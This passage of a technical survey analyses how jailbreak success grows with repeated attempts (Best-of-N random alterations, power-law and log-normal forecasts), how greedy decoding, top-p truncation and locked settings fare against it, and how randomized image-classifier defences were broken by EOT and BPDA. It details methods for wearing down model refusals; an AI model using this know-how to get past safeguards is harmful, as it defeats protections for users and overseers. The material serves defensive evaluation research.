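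A fitted α and β apply to only one combination of requests, attack, model and judge. If a provider changes the temperature, someone has to collect the 100 samples again and refit the curve. The forecast also assumes an attacker who keeps retrying a fixed list of requests, so the end of the curve depends on the hardest ones. For a service that answers many different requests once each, the easiest requests matter most. For that case, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) fits a line to the ten highest-risk queries in a small evaluation and extends it to estimate the risk of the worst query in a much larger set.

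### Does the power law last?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes the law itself. They add an exponential term to the failure rate:

1 − ASR@k ≈ C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

The value of μ depends on the hardest requests. If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law remains. If p has a small minimum above zero, μ is approximately equal to that minimum, and the exponential term dominates once k is well above 1/μ. With a minimum p of 0.1%, for instance, this term multiplies the failure rate by 0.37 at 1,000 attempts and by 0.00005 at 10,000.

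In their experiments, the attacker's failure rate followed the slow power law under repeated sampling without an adversarial prompt. Adding text optimised by GCG or AutoDAN made the rate fall much faster on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as the formula with a positive μ predicts. On a stronger model, listed as GPT-Turbo-4.5, the rate still followed something close to a power law under attack. They conclude that the crossover depends on the attack's strength relative to the model's safety training.

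Biroli rejects both the fixed power law and this explanation of the crossover. In *Escaping Alignment*, the barrier against each request is −log(p), with p averaged over random alterations, and these barriers are roughly normally distributed across requests. That makes p roughly log-normal. A log-normal distribution has fewer values extremely close to zero than any power law does, so the hardest requests take fewer attempts than a power law would predict, and the exponent keeps rising as the attacker continues. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli measured an exponent of 0.33 at 30 attempts, 0.63 at 300 and 0.89 at 3,000, whereas under a power law it would settle at a constant value.

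Biroli also compared forecasts by fitting each law to at most 100 altered versions of each of 400 requests, then predicting the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 versions. Across two Qwen models and three ways of judging the replies, the log-normal law's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.23, the Beta law's by 1.25 to 1.95, and a directly fitted power law's by 1.4 to 20. This doesn't undermine the accuracy Feng and colleagues reported, because they extrapolated only tenfold from their data. For the smaller Qwen model, the Beta and log-normal forecasts were equally good up to about 300 attempts and diverged after that.

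Biroli attributes the crossover to the hardest request in any finite dataset. Once the attacker has broken nearly everything else, that request dominates the average failure rate, which then decays exponentially. The last rows of the 31-request table show this effect, though the model responds the same way throughout. When Biroli recalculated the curve with random subsets of the 400 requests, each subset followed the general law until its own hardest request dominated the average, which happened later in larger subsets.

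Mistakes by the judge can have the same effect. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies gives every request an apparent p of at least 1%, so nearly every request appears broken within a few hundred attempts. Under Biroli's main judge, the smaller Qwen model crossed over at roughly 110 attempts. But a human audit of replies to the 20 hardest requests found that only 2 of the 97 replies flagged by that judge alone were harmful. Under a stricter judge, five requests were still unbroken after 10,000 attempts, and the fitted law put the crossover at about 20,000.

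These results show that a crossover on a benchmark doesn't prove that every possible request has a minimum p, but they don't rule out such a minimum. Biroli used random noise and random changes to characters, while Halder and colleagues saw the crossover when they added optimised text, which might well raise p on even the hardest requests. Repeating the optimised-text attack with many more requests and a strict judge could settle the matter. If the crossover moves to larger k as the dataset grows, the finite dataset is responsible, and if it stays where it is, the minimum is probably real.

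Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran use yet another curve, a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off. They plot success against computation because they compare four kinds of attack, and an attempt takes much more computation in some than in others. Their curve therefore isn't a direct alternative to laws for repeated sampling.

### What a lower p is worth

If a decoding setting divides every p by ten, an attacker with ten times as many attempts gets back to the original success rate, because the failure rate depends on p and k almost entirely through their product. This holds for all the laws, including the Beta and log-normal ones. The laws differ in how much the setting helps against an attacker who can't make the extra attempts.

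Under the power-law curves for the 2024 models, dividing every p by ten moves each model one column to the left. After 10,000 attempts, success would be 67% instead of 82% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 34% instead of 55% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. A tenfold reduction in ASR@1 therefore only modestly reduces a persistent attacker's success.

Under a log-normal law, the benefit grows with the number of attempts because the exponent grows too. With the exponents Biroli measured on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same setting would leave five or six times as many requests unbroken after 3,000 attempts. Beyond a crossover to exponential decay, the difference can be larger still. If the hardest request has p = 0.1%, it has a 0.005% chance of staying unbroken after 10,000 attempts, but a 37% chance if the setting cuts p to a tenth of that. However, this is also the case where the attacker can be most confident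 of eventually breaking every request, since about 30,000 attempts would give a 95% chance of breaking the hardest one even with the setting in place.

A setting could also make hard requests disproportionately harder. Under the simple temperature rule that Biroli tested, halving T squares p. A request with p = 1% would need 100 times as many attempts, and one with p = 0.1% would need 1,000 times as many. If success had followed a power law before, the exponent would halve, and the attacker would have to roughly square the number of attempts. That would be a far better defence than multiplying the attempts by a fixed factor. However, real models followed the rule only partly, and squaring p leaves it unchanged for a request on which it is already 100%.

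Only reducing p to zero stops repeated sampling altogether, and no finite number of failed attempts can prove that p is zero. If n independent attempts all fail, p could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. Even so, p could be as high as 1.5%, which would give an attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 200 attempts.

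Willison (2026) describes a longer test, in which people emailed an AI agent running on the same model and tried to make it reveal a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed. By the same rule, p was probably below 0.05% for a typical attempt by that group, though a more skilled attacker might have done better. The result also applies only to that agent and its instructions. The attack from the coding test succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on. By the 200th attempt, its success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

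## Are greedy decoding and truncated sampling safer?

An attacker who keeps asking will eventually succeed unless p, the probability of success on each attempt, is exactly zero. A positive temperature alone cannot make p zero, but greedy decoding and truncated sampling can.

In the two-token example at T = 1, with "refuse" leading "comply" by 4 logits, the model refuses 98.2% of the time. An attacker who sends the same request 100 times has an 84% chance of getting at least one compliant reply. With top-p sampling at a threshold of 0.95, the decoder discards "comply" because the probability of "refuse" alone exceeds the threshold, so the attacker's chance is zero however many times they try. Greedy decoding has the same effect because it always picks the most likely token. Either setting would stop an attacker who only resends the same blunt request.

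### The zero applies to one prompt

Suppose the attacker rewords the request and narrows the gap from 4 logits to 2. "Refuse" now has 88.1% of the probability, which is short of the threshold, so the decoder has to keep "comply" as well. The chance of compliance goes from zero straight to 11.9%, exactly what it would be without truncation. The table shows the chance of a compliant reply at other gaps, where a negative number means that "comply" leads:

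| Lead of "refuse" in logits | T = 1 | T = 1, top-p 0.95 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 0% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 0% |
| −1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 100% |
| −3 | 95.3% | 100% | 100% |

With two tokens and a threshold P, top-p sampling removes "comply" when "refuse" leads by at least

g* = T · ln(P / (1 − P))

For P = 0.95 and T = 1, g* is 2.94 logits. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 halves it to 1.47, so truncation protects more prompts. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increases it to 4.60, and "comply" survives even in the original example. Greedy decoding protects the most prompts, since "refuse" only has to be ahead of "comply". But truncation and greedy decoding both help the attacker once "comply" is far enough ahead, because they discard "refuse". The last row shows this for top-p, where a prompt that used to fail about one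 time in 20 now always works.

Top-k sampling offers less protection here because it keeps tokens by rank, regardless of their probability. With k = 40, a compliant opening token that ranks second can still be sampled, even if its probability is tiny.

Real replies also have many steps. For p to be exactly zero, the decoder must block every harmful reply at some step, including replies that begin as refusals and later turn harmful.

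An attacker doesn't need to know the gap to exploit this, because random changes to the request will move it. Suppose that "refuse" leads by 4 logits for 90% of the possible alterations and by 1 logit for another 8%, while "comply" leads by 1 logit for the remaining 2%. The attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then:

| Attack | T = 1 | T = 1, top-p 0.95 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
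| Original request (gap of 4) every time | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| New random alteration every time | 99.5% | 97% | 87% |

Greedy decoding protects completely against the first attack but only slightly against the second. Each prompt either always works or never does, and the attacker only has to find one that works.

### Best-of-N at temperature zero

Hughes and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on the leading models of 2024. When they sent each unaltered request 500 times at T = 0, the success rate stayed flat for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. This matches the best case for greedy decoding, in which an attacker gains almost nothing by repeating a request.

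They then repeated the full Best-of-N attack, with up to 10,000 random alterations per request, at T = 0 instead of T = 1. The attack was less effective at T = 0, but how much less varied widely between models. Success fell by 0.7 percentage points from 92% against Claude 3 Opus, and by 27.7 points, from 50% to about 22%, against Gemini 1.5 Pro. Hughes and colleagues call the differences surprisingly small, and attribute the attack's resilience to the variety that the alterations add. Attacks through images followed the same pattern. The differences were larger for audio, possibly because the models filter audio input heavily, which weakens the alterations' effect.

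"Surprisingly small" fits the result for Claude 3 Opus but not the one for Gemini 1.5 Pro. At T = 1, the attack on Gemini broke 23% of the requests after 500 attempts. With greedy decoding, 10,000 attempts broke slightly fewer. This slowdown of more than twenty times would matter to an attacker who pays for each attempt or risks losing an account, but the attack still broke more than a fifth of the requests.

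A second experiment helps to explain why the models differed. Hughes and colleagues ran the resampling test described earlier at T = 0 as well as at T = 1. The table shows how often successful prompts worked again:

| Model | T = 1 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
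| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

Successful prompts were slightly more reliable at T = 0 for every model, though only barely for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The distribution of reliability changed more than the average. At T = 0, prompts tended to work either nearly every time or hardly ever.

Both results follow from the two-token example. Suppose "comply" leads by 1 logit for half of the successful prompts, and "refuse" leads by 2 for the other half, which succeeded by luck. At T = 1, the first half work 73% of the time and the second half 12%, for an average of 42.5%. Under greedy decoding, the first half always work and the second half never do, so the average rises to 50%.

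On this reading, reliability at T = 0 is roughly the share of the attack's successes that made compliance the model's most likely response. That share was about half for Claude 3 Opus, which would explain why greedy decoding hardly slowed the attack. It was only 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so most of the successes depended on randomly sampling a less likely response, which greedy decoding prevents.

The same experiment points to a drawback of greedy decoding. A prompt that works at T = 0 will probably work again for anyone who copies it, whereas one that works 12% of the time is much less useful to share. Repeatability also helps defenders, who can reproduce a reported jailbreak and check whether a fix worked.

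### Fewer attempts on smaller models

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* allows a similar comparison with only 25 attempts. It used 450 requests ranging from violent crime to unqualified legal advice, so many of them are milder than those in HarmBench. The table shows success rates for the original request with greedy decoding, and for 25 versions of it with randomly deleted characters at T = 0 and T = 1. To limit the effect of the judge's mistakes, an attack with deletions counts as successful only if the judge flags at least two of the 25 replies.

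| Model | Original, greedy | With deletions, greedy | With deletions, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | 29.8% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | 38.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | 66.4% | 74.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | 61.3% | 70.0% |

Deleting a few characters from the requests raised attack success under greedy decoding by 12 to 21 percentage points. GPT-4o, which was tested only with greedy decoding, had a smaller increase, from 34.9% to 44.2%. On the altered requests, attack success was up to 9 points lower with greedy decoding than with sampling at T = 1, but it was no lower for Llama 3.1.

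Neither this experiment nor the one by Hughes and colleagues isolated the effect of top-k or top-p, so the case against relying on truncated sampling rests on the arithmetic above. An attack that works under greedy decoding should also usually work under truncation, because truncation never removes the most likely token.

### Why the same prompt can get different replies at T = 0

Greedy decoding isn't perfectly repeatable, mainly because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Many language models run in bfloat16, or BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then adds 1, the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each result rounds down to 1.

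A model does a huge number of such additions for every token. To save time, servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the low-level arithmetic programs, called kernels, may split a sum differently depending on the batch's size. Other people's traffic can therefore slightly change the logits for an identical prompt. If the top two tokens were almost tied, greedy decoding may then pick a different one, and the rest of the reply can diverge.

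In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities by running the same prompts 50 times in different batches on four open models. Larger batches caused more variation, but model size made little difference. The logits fluctuated by similar amounts at all probability levels, but the probabilities changed noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from the softmax formula. At T = 1, a small shift δ in the logit gap between two tokens changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. A shift of 0.05 therefore moves a 50% probability by 1.25 percentage points, but a 98.2% probability by only 0.09 points.

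Rounding is therefore very unlikely to overturn a firm refusal. When the model's top tokens are nearly tied, though, an attacker has some chance of getting a different result by resending the same prompt. Top-p sampling has a similar weakness, because rounding can put a refusal token with almost exactly 95% of the probability on either side of a 0.95 threshold. Hughes and colleagues also saw replies vary at T = 0, but they considered rounding a minor contributor to Best-of-N compared with the alterations to the prompt.

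The effect on long replies can be much larger. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one example, the most likely next word was "know" in one run (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") and "have" in another (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know").

On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied between configurations with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems. On the larger MATH500 test, the standard deviation was only 1.04 points. DeepSeek's model writes long chains of reasoning, which contain many possible near-ties. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct doesn't, and its standard deviation on AIME was 1.71 points. Yuan and colleagues didn't test refusals, but a model that reasons at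 length before deciding whether to refuse may be similarly sensitive.

Using 32-bit arithmetic almost completely eliminated the variation on AIME, but storing the model in that format takes twice as much memory. LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, uses less memory by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, in which kernels from the company Thinking Machines Lab add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This makes replies bit-for-bit identical but slows the system. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the random draws. Hydari and Iqbal note that users of a managed service usually can't control the batching.

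Perfect repeatability would close a small gap in the protection against identical prompts. An attacker could get around it by changing one letter.

### Does deterministic decoding hide risk?

Joshi and colleagues argue that making models deterministic is the wrong goal, and that for safety it creates an illusion of robustness. If the greedy reply to a prompt is a refusal, a greedy test records no risk at all, even when someone who samples several replies could get a harmful one. They call such prompts "concealed risk", and define an index for the share of a model's total risk that a greedy test misses:

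I(k) = (ASR@k with sampling − ASR with greedy decoding) / ASR@k with sampling

Their table compares one greedy reply with eight sampled replies. For Phi-2, an older small model, the attack success rate rises from 60% to 75%, giving an index of 0.20. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, it rises from 3% to 28%, giving an index of 0.89. They conclude that more capable models look safest under greedy decoding, which misses most of their risk.

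These numbers are weak evidence because they may not be measurements of real models. The table's caption attributes the pattern to "our simulations", and the caption to another table, on reasoning, refers to "simulated values".

The comparison also changes both the decoder and the number of attempts. A 28% success rate with eight samples could correspond to a single-sample rate from 4% to 28%, depending on how the risk is spread across prompts. At 4%, one sampled reply would be hardly more dangerous than the greedy one, and nearly all of the "concealed" risk would come from the seven extra attempts.

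The trend across models is also less striking than it looks. The two success rates differ by 25 to 27 points for five of the seven models, and by less for the two weakest. Among those five, the index rises mainly because the total in its denominator falls.

The basic argument is still correct, and some data support it. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* reports that success on unaltered requests rose from 23.6% with greedy decoding to 44.9% at T = 1 for Llama 3 8B, and from 14.0% to 34.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's text implies that the sampled figures allow 25 replies per request, but a table caption describes a single reply. If the text is right, these results combine the effects of temperature and repetition, as the index does. Either way, a greedy test would have badly underestimated the risk of a service that samples and lets users try again.

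The argument applies when the test and the service use different decoding settings. If the service also uses greedy decoding, it won't produce an unlikely harmful reply to a given prompt, and the greedy test gives the right result for that prompt. But the test misses the risk from slightly different prompts, which the Best-of-N results show can be large. Joshi and colleagues also warn that determinism makes an exploit reliable once somebody has found it, which agrees with the resampling results at T = 0. They accept that deterministic modes are useful for debugging and for checking that an update hasn't broken anything.

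### What locking the settings prevents

As described earlier, Anthropic has taken these choices away from users of its recent models, and OpenAI has restricted them.

Locking the decoding settings stops attackers from choosing the best ones for each prompt. In the two-token example, an attacker who could choose freely would use T = 2 when "refuse" leads by 4 logits, raising the chance of compliance from 1.8% to 11.9%. When "comply" leads by 2, the attacker would use greedy decoding and raise it from 88.1% to 100%. If the provider fixes T = 1, the first prompt needs six to seven times as many attempts, while the second still usually works on the first try. Locking also blocks the attack that Huang, Gupta and colleagues demonstrated in 2023, which changed only the decoding settings.

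Locking the decoding settings does not stop a user from rewording a request, sending it again, or trying a prompt optimised on another model. A provider could also lock a setting that isn't cautious, such as a temperature of 1, which leaves every unlikely harmful reply possible. Locking greedy decoding removes many of those replies but may reduce quality, since greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, a problem that top-p sampling was designed to avoid. Locking also hinders safety research, because outside testers can no longer compare settings on the model that people use.

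Developers can't enforce decoding settings on a model with open weights. Anyone who downloads it can restore every token that truncation would have removed, or skip sampling and search the model's probabilities directly for a harmful reply.

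## How did earlier random and gradient-hiding defences fail?

Random defences have a longer history in image classification than in language models. Many looked strong when first published but failed within a year or two, after other researchers attacked them more carefully.

An image classifier uses a picture's pixel values to score each possible label. An adversarial example is a picture with changes too small for people to notice that make the classifier choose a wrong label. Researchers usually limit how far the attacker may change any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A common limit, or distortion bound, is 0.031, which is 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. To find an adversarial example, the attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels, which shows whether brightening or darkening each one would increase the error. A single-step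 attack moves every pixel as far as the limit allows in the direction that increases the error. An iterative attack, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit. Iterative attacks are normally stronger, because a gradient is only accurate near the point where it was computed.

All of these attacks need a useful gradient, so a defence can look strong because it ruins the gradient, even though the harmful pictures still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence.

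### Three ways to hide a gradient

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step of the defence has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero, but a slightly larger change flips a digit.

Athalye and colleagues got around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get the classifier's output, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function replaced the step that hides it. If that step only cleans up the picture and returns something similar, the smooth function can return its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still leads to an adversarial example after enough iterations. Thermometer encoding on its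 own had appeared to keep accuracy at 50% under attack with a distortion of 0.031, and BPDA reduced it to 0%.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations before classifying the picture. The gradient of the chain is a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to almost 14,000, so the gradient can be far too small or too large for the attacker to use. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to turn each picture into a more typical one, was reported to be 46% accurate under attack. BPDA cut that to 9%. The attacker can also avoid differentiating the chain by searching only among pictures that the clean-up step would leave unchanged.

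Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes a random choice each time it runs, either in the network or in how it prepares the image. A gradient computed for one choice may point in the wrong direction for the next. Of the kinds of gradient hiding, this is the most similar to random sampling in a language model.

### Averaging out the randomness

Against a random defence, the attacker can aim at the average result. Let t be a random transformation of the picture x, and let f be the classifier's output. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses

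∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

where E is the average over the defence's random choices and t₁ to tₙ are n transformations that the attacker samples. The equality holds because an average is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. With two equally likely transformations, the attacker could compute both gradients and take the mean. With thousands, a random sample gives an estimate.

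Averaging more sampled gradients quickly improves the estimate. If the true slope for one pixel is 1, and the defence adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every gradient, a single sampled gradient has the wrong sign 37% of the time. An average of 10 has the wrong sign 15% of the time, and an average of 100 only 0.04% of the time. The error depends on the noise and the number of samples, not on the number of possible transformations, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll hardly depends on the size of the country.

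*Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes its own random defence, notes that the average output over the random transformations, E[f(t(x))], is a deterministic classifier. An attacker who uses EOT is therefore attacking a fixed classifier whose output can only be estimated from noisy samples. The paper also criticises evaluations of random defences for typically averaging only 10 to 30 samples. An image can fool the average of 10 random runs by chance even when the full average would be correct, so an evaluator who uses too few samples can declare a defence broken too early.

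### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, took their idea from game theory, where the best strategy against an opponent is often to act at random. Their defence needs no retraining and changes a network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. In every layer, it draws activations at random, with larger ones more likely to be drawn, then sets the rest to zero and scales up the ones it drew to compensate.

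They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows accuracy under an iterative attack at different limits, in brightness levels out of 256:

| Network under attack | Source of the gradients | No attack | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended network | 89.8% | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| With random pruning | Network with random pruning | 83.3% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
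| With random pruning | Undefended network | 83.3% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

The third row shows that an attacker did much more damage by ignoring the defence and computing the gradients on the undefended network. The defended network was therefore vulnerable to pictures that the direct attack had failed to find, even though the results in the second row look excellent. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the difference and explained that attacks on the pruned network are noisier and take more computation.

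Athalye and colleagues then averaged 10 sampled gradients at every step. Accuracy fell to 9% at a distortion of 0.015, which is about 4 brightness levels, and to 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong 10 times out of 10, accuracy at 0.031 was below 10%.

They write that the defence's designers had tested it with only one gradient step. Most of the original tests did work that way, but the iterative attack in the table's second row also averaged 10 samples per step, so averaging alone can't explain the fall from 76.7% to 9%. The original attack moved each pixel by one level at a time, so with a limit of 4 levels it took only four steps. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) lists 500 steps for the later attack. The defence also divided by numbers close to zero, which made the gradients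 explode, and Athalye and colleagues had to fix this.

### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a defence that randomly alters the picture without changing the network. It enlarges a picture of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331, which gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Combined with a network trained on adversarial examples, the defence came second among 107 teams in a 2017 defence contest.

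They considered three attackers. The first didn't know about the random changes, the second optimised the picture for one fixed pattern, and the third optimised it for 21 fixed patterns at once. The table shows the accuracy of Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, with the defence in place:

| Attack | Unaware of defence | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, 10 levels | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
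| DeepFool (iterative) | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner (iterative) | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The strongest possible attacker would consider all 12,528 patterns, which Xie and colleagues dismissed as "computationally impossible". Their own results gave some reason for doubt, because considering 21 patterns instead of one had already cut accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack by more than 34 points.

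With EOT, the attacker doesn't have to try every pattern. Athalye and colleagues drew new random patterns at each step so that the picture could not overfit to a fixed set. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0% at a distortion of 0.031, and the attack made the classifier choose a specific wrong label for every picture. They again required each picture to succeed 10 times out of 10. With 95% confidence, that puts the per-attempt success probability p above about 74%, so these attacks did not depend on lucky draws or on the small-sample problem that *Stochastic Security* describes.

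### Signs that a gradient is misleading

Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. They only partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples so that it learns to label them correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the results reported for either. The stronger of the two kept 47% accuracy at a distortion of 0.031, without hiding gradients or making random choices at test time.

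The paper lists five signs that an evaluation may be measuring masked gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no distortion limit still fails on some pictures.
- Random guessing within the limit, with perhaps 100,000 tries, finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
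- A larger distortion limit doesn't raise the success rate.

In each case a stronger attacker does no better than a weaker one, or an attack that should be certain to succeed fails, so the attack must be flawed. The random pruning results closely fit the second sign, because attacks using another network's gradients worked better than attacks using the defended network's own. The random resizing results resemble the first, since accuracy was 32.8% under the single-step attack and at least 62.9% under the iterative ones. That comparison is less clean because the iterative attacks looked for the smallest change that would work and measured distortion differently. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case.

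### Defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with a test against an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got around all of them using only known techniques. They concluded that designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out what an attack on their own defence required. Several of the 13 defences used randomness, and these failed for different reasons.

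ME-Net discards a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers attacked it using BPDA for the reconstruction, but did not average over the random selection, and measured 35% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 sampled gradients per step and reduced accuracy to 15%. When they removed the random step and attacked the underlying network alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining robustness therefore seems to have come from training on incomplete images, and little from the randomness at test time. A version that also used adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training gives by itself.

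Mixup Inference blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the network's scores. To account for the randomness, its designers ran several attacks and averaged the resulting images, but each attack was weak. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the random blends at every step of the attack. Accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

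Averaging was not enough to defeat a third defence, called "The Odds are Odd", which adds noise to a picture and rejects the picture if the classifier's scores change in a suspicious way. When its designers tested it with EOT, most attacks failed because they pushed the classifier towards unusually high confidence in the wrong label, which was itself suspicious. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the scores imitate those of an ordinary picture from another class. Combined with EOT, this attack always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected none of the pictures.

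The simplest failure was in a classifier that sampled random internal variables for every decision. This randomness made its answers vary so much that it mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered pictures. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake. With a 5% error rate, 59 submissions give a 95% chance of at least one error. Averaging more samples per decision would fix this but require more computation.

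Averaging also defeated a defence that used no randomness. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps erratically when the picture changes slightly. Its designers intended these jumps to make its gradients useless to attackers. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly different copies of the picture, accuracy fell from a reported 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version with adversarial training.

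*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to four random defences whose designers had all used EOT in their tests. EOT estimates the gradient well at one exact picture but gives no information about nearby pictures, where the gradient may be quite different. In tests with 100 steps on two sets of small photographs, averaging over nearby pictures as well left accuracy 0.7 to 28.2 percentage points lower than ordinary PGD did. The largest difference was between 39.0% accuracy under PGD and 10.8% with the averaging added.

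### Was the randomness ever a serious obstacle?

Gao and colleagues reran attacks on five of the defences that EOT had helped to break, but switched off the averaging. Each step used a single sampled gradient, and they adjusted the number and size of the steps:

| Defence | Gradients with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradients without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random input transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
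| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| The Odds are Odd | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

An ordinary attack with 200 gradients thus defeated the defence with 12,528 patterns. It worked because an iterative attack already does some averaging: if each step is small, errors in opposite directions tend to cancel over hundreds of steps. Gao and colleagues kept the rest of each attack, including the changed goal that had defeated The Odds are Odd, so their results show only that averaging within each step was unnecessary.

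Averaging gradients within each step becomes worthwhile when the defence is noisier. Gao and colleagues attacked a classifier that adds heavy random noise to every picture. Using 1,000 gradients per picture, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of 10 samples each, and 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one sample each. Stronger randomness did slow the attack, but it also caused a different problem.

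A classifier is invariant to a defence's random choices if it gives the same label whatever those choices are. A classifier that lacks this invariance makes random mistakes on ordinary pictures. But if the invariance is perfect, removing the defence would change nothing, so the defence cannot be protecting anything. Designers who add a lot of noise usually retrain the classifier to cope with it, which removes the source of the apparent protection.

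Gao and colleagues prove this for a simple case with one number instead of a picture. The number comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either +1 or −1, and the classifier guesses the mean from the number's sign. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift the number by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

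| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, many votes | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The third column gives the proof's measure of robustness. By that measure, noise helps until retraining and voting remove the gain. The last column gives the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right both with and without an attack. Noise lowers this share because it causes more extra mistakes on ordinary inputs than it prevents successful attacks.

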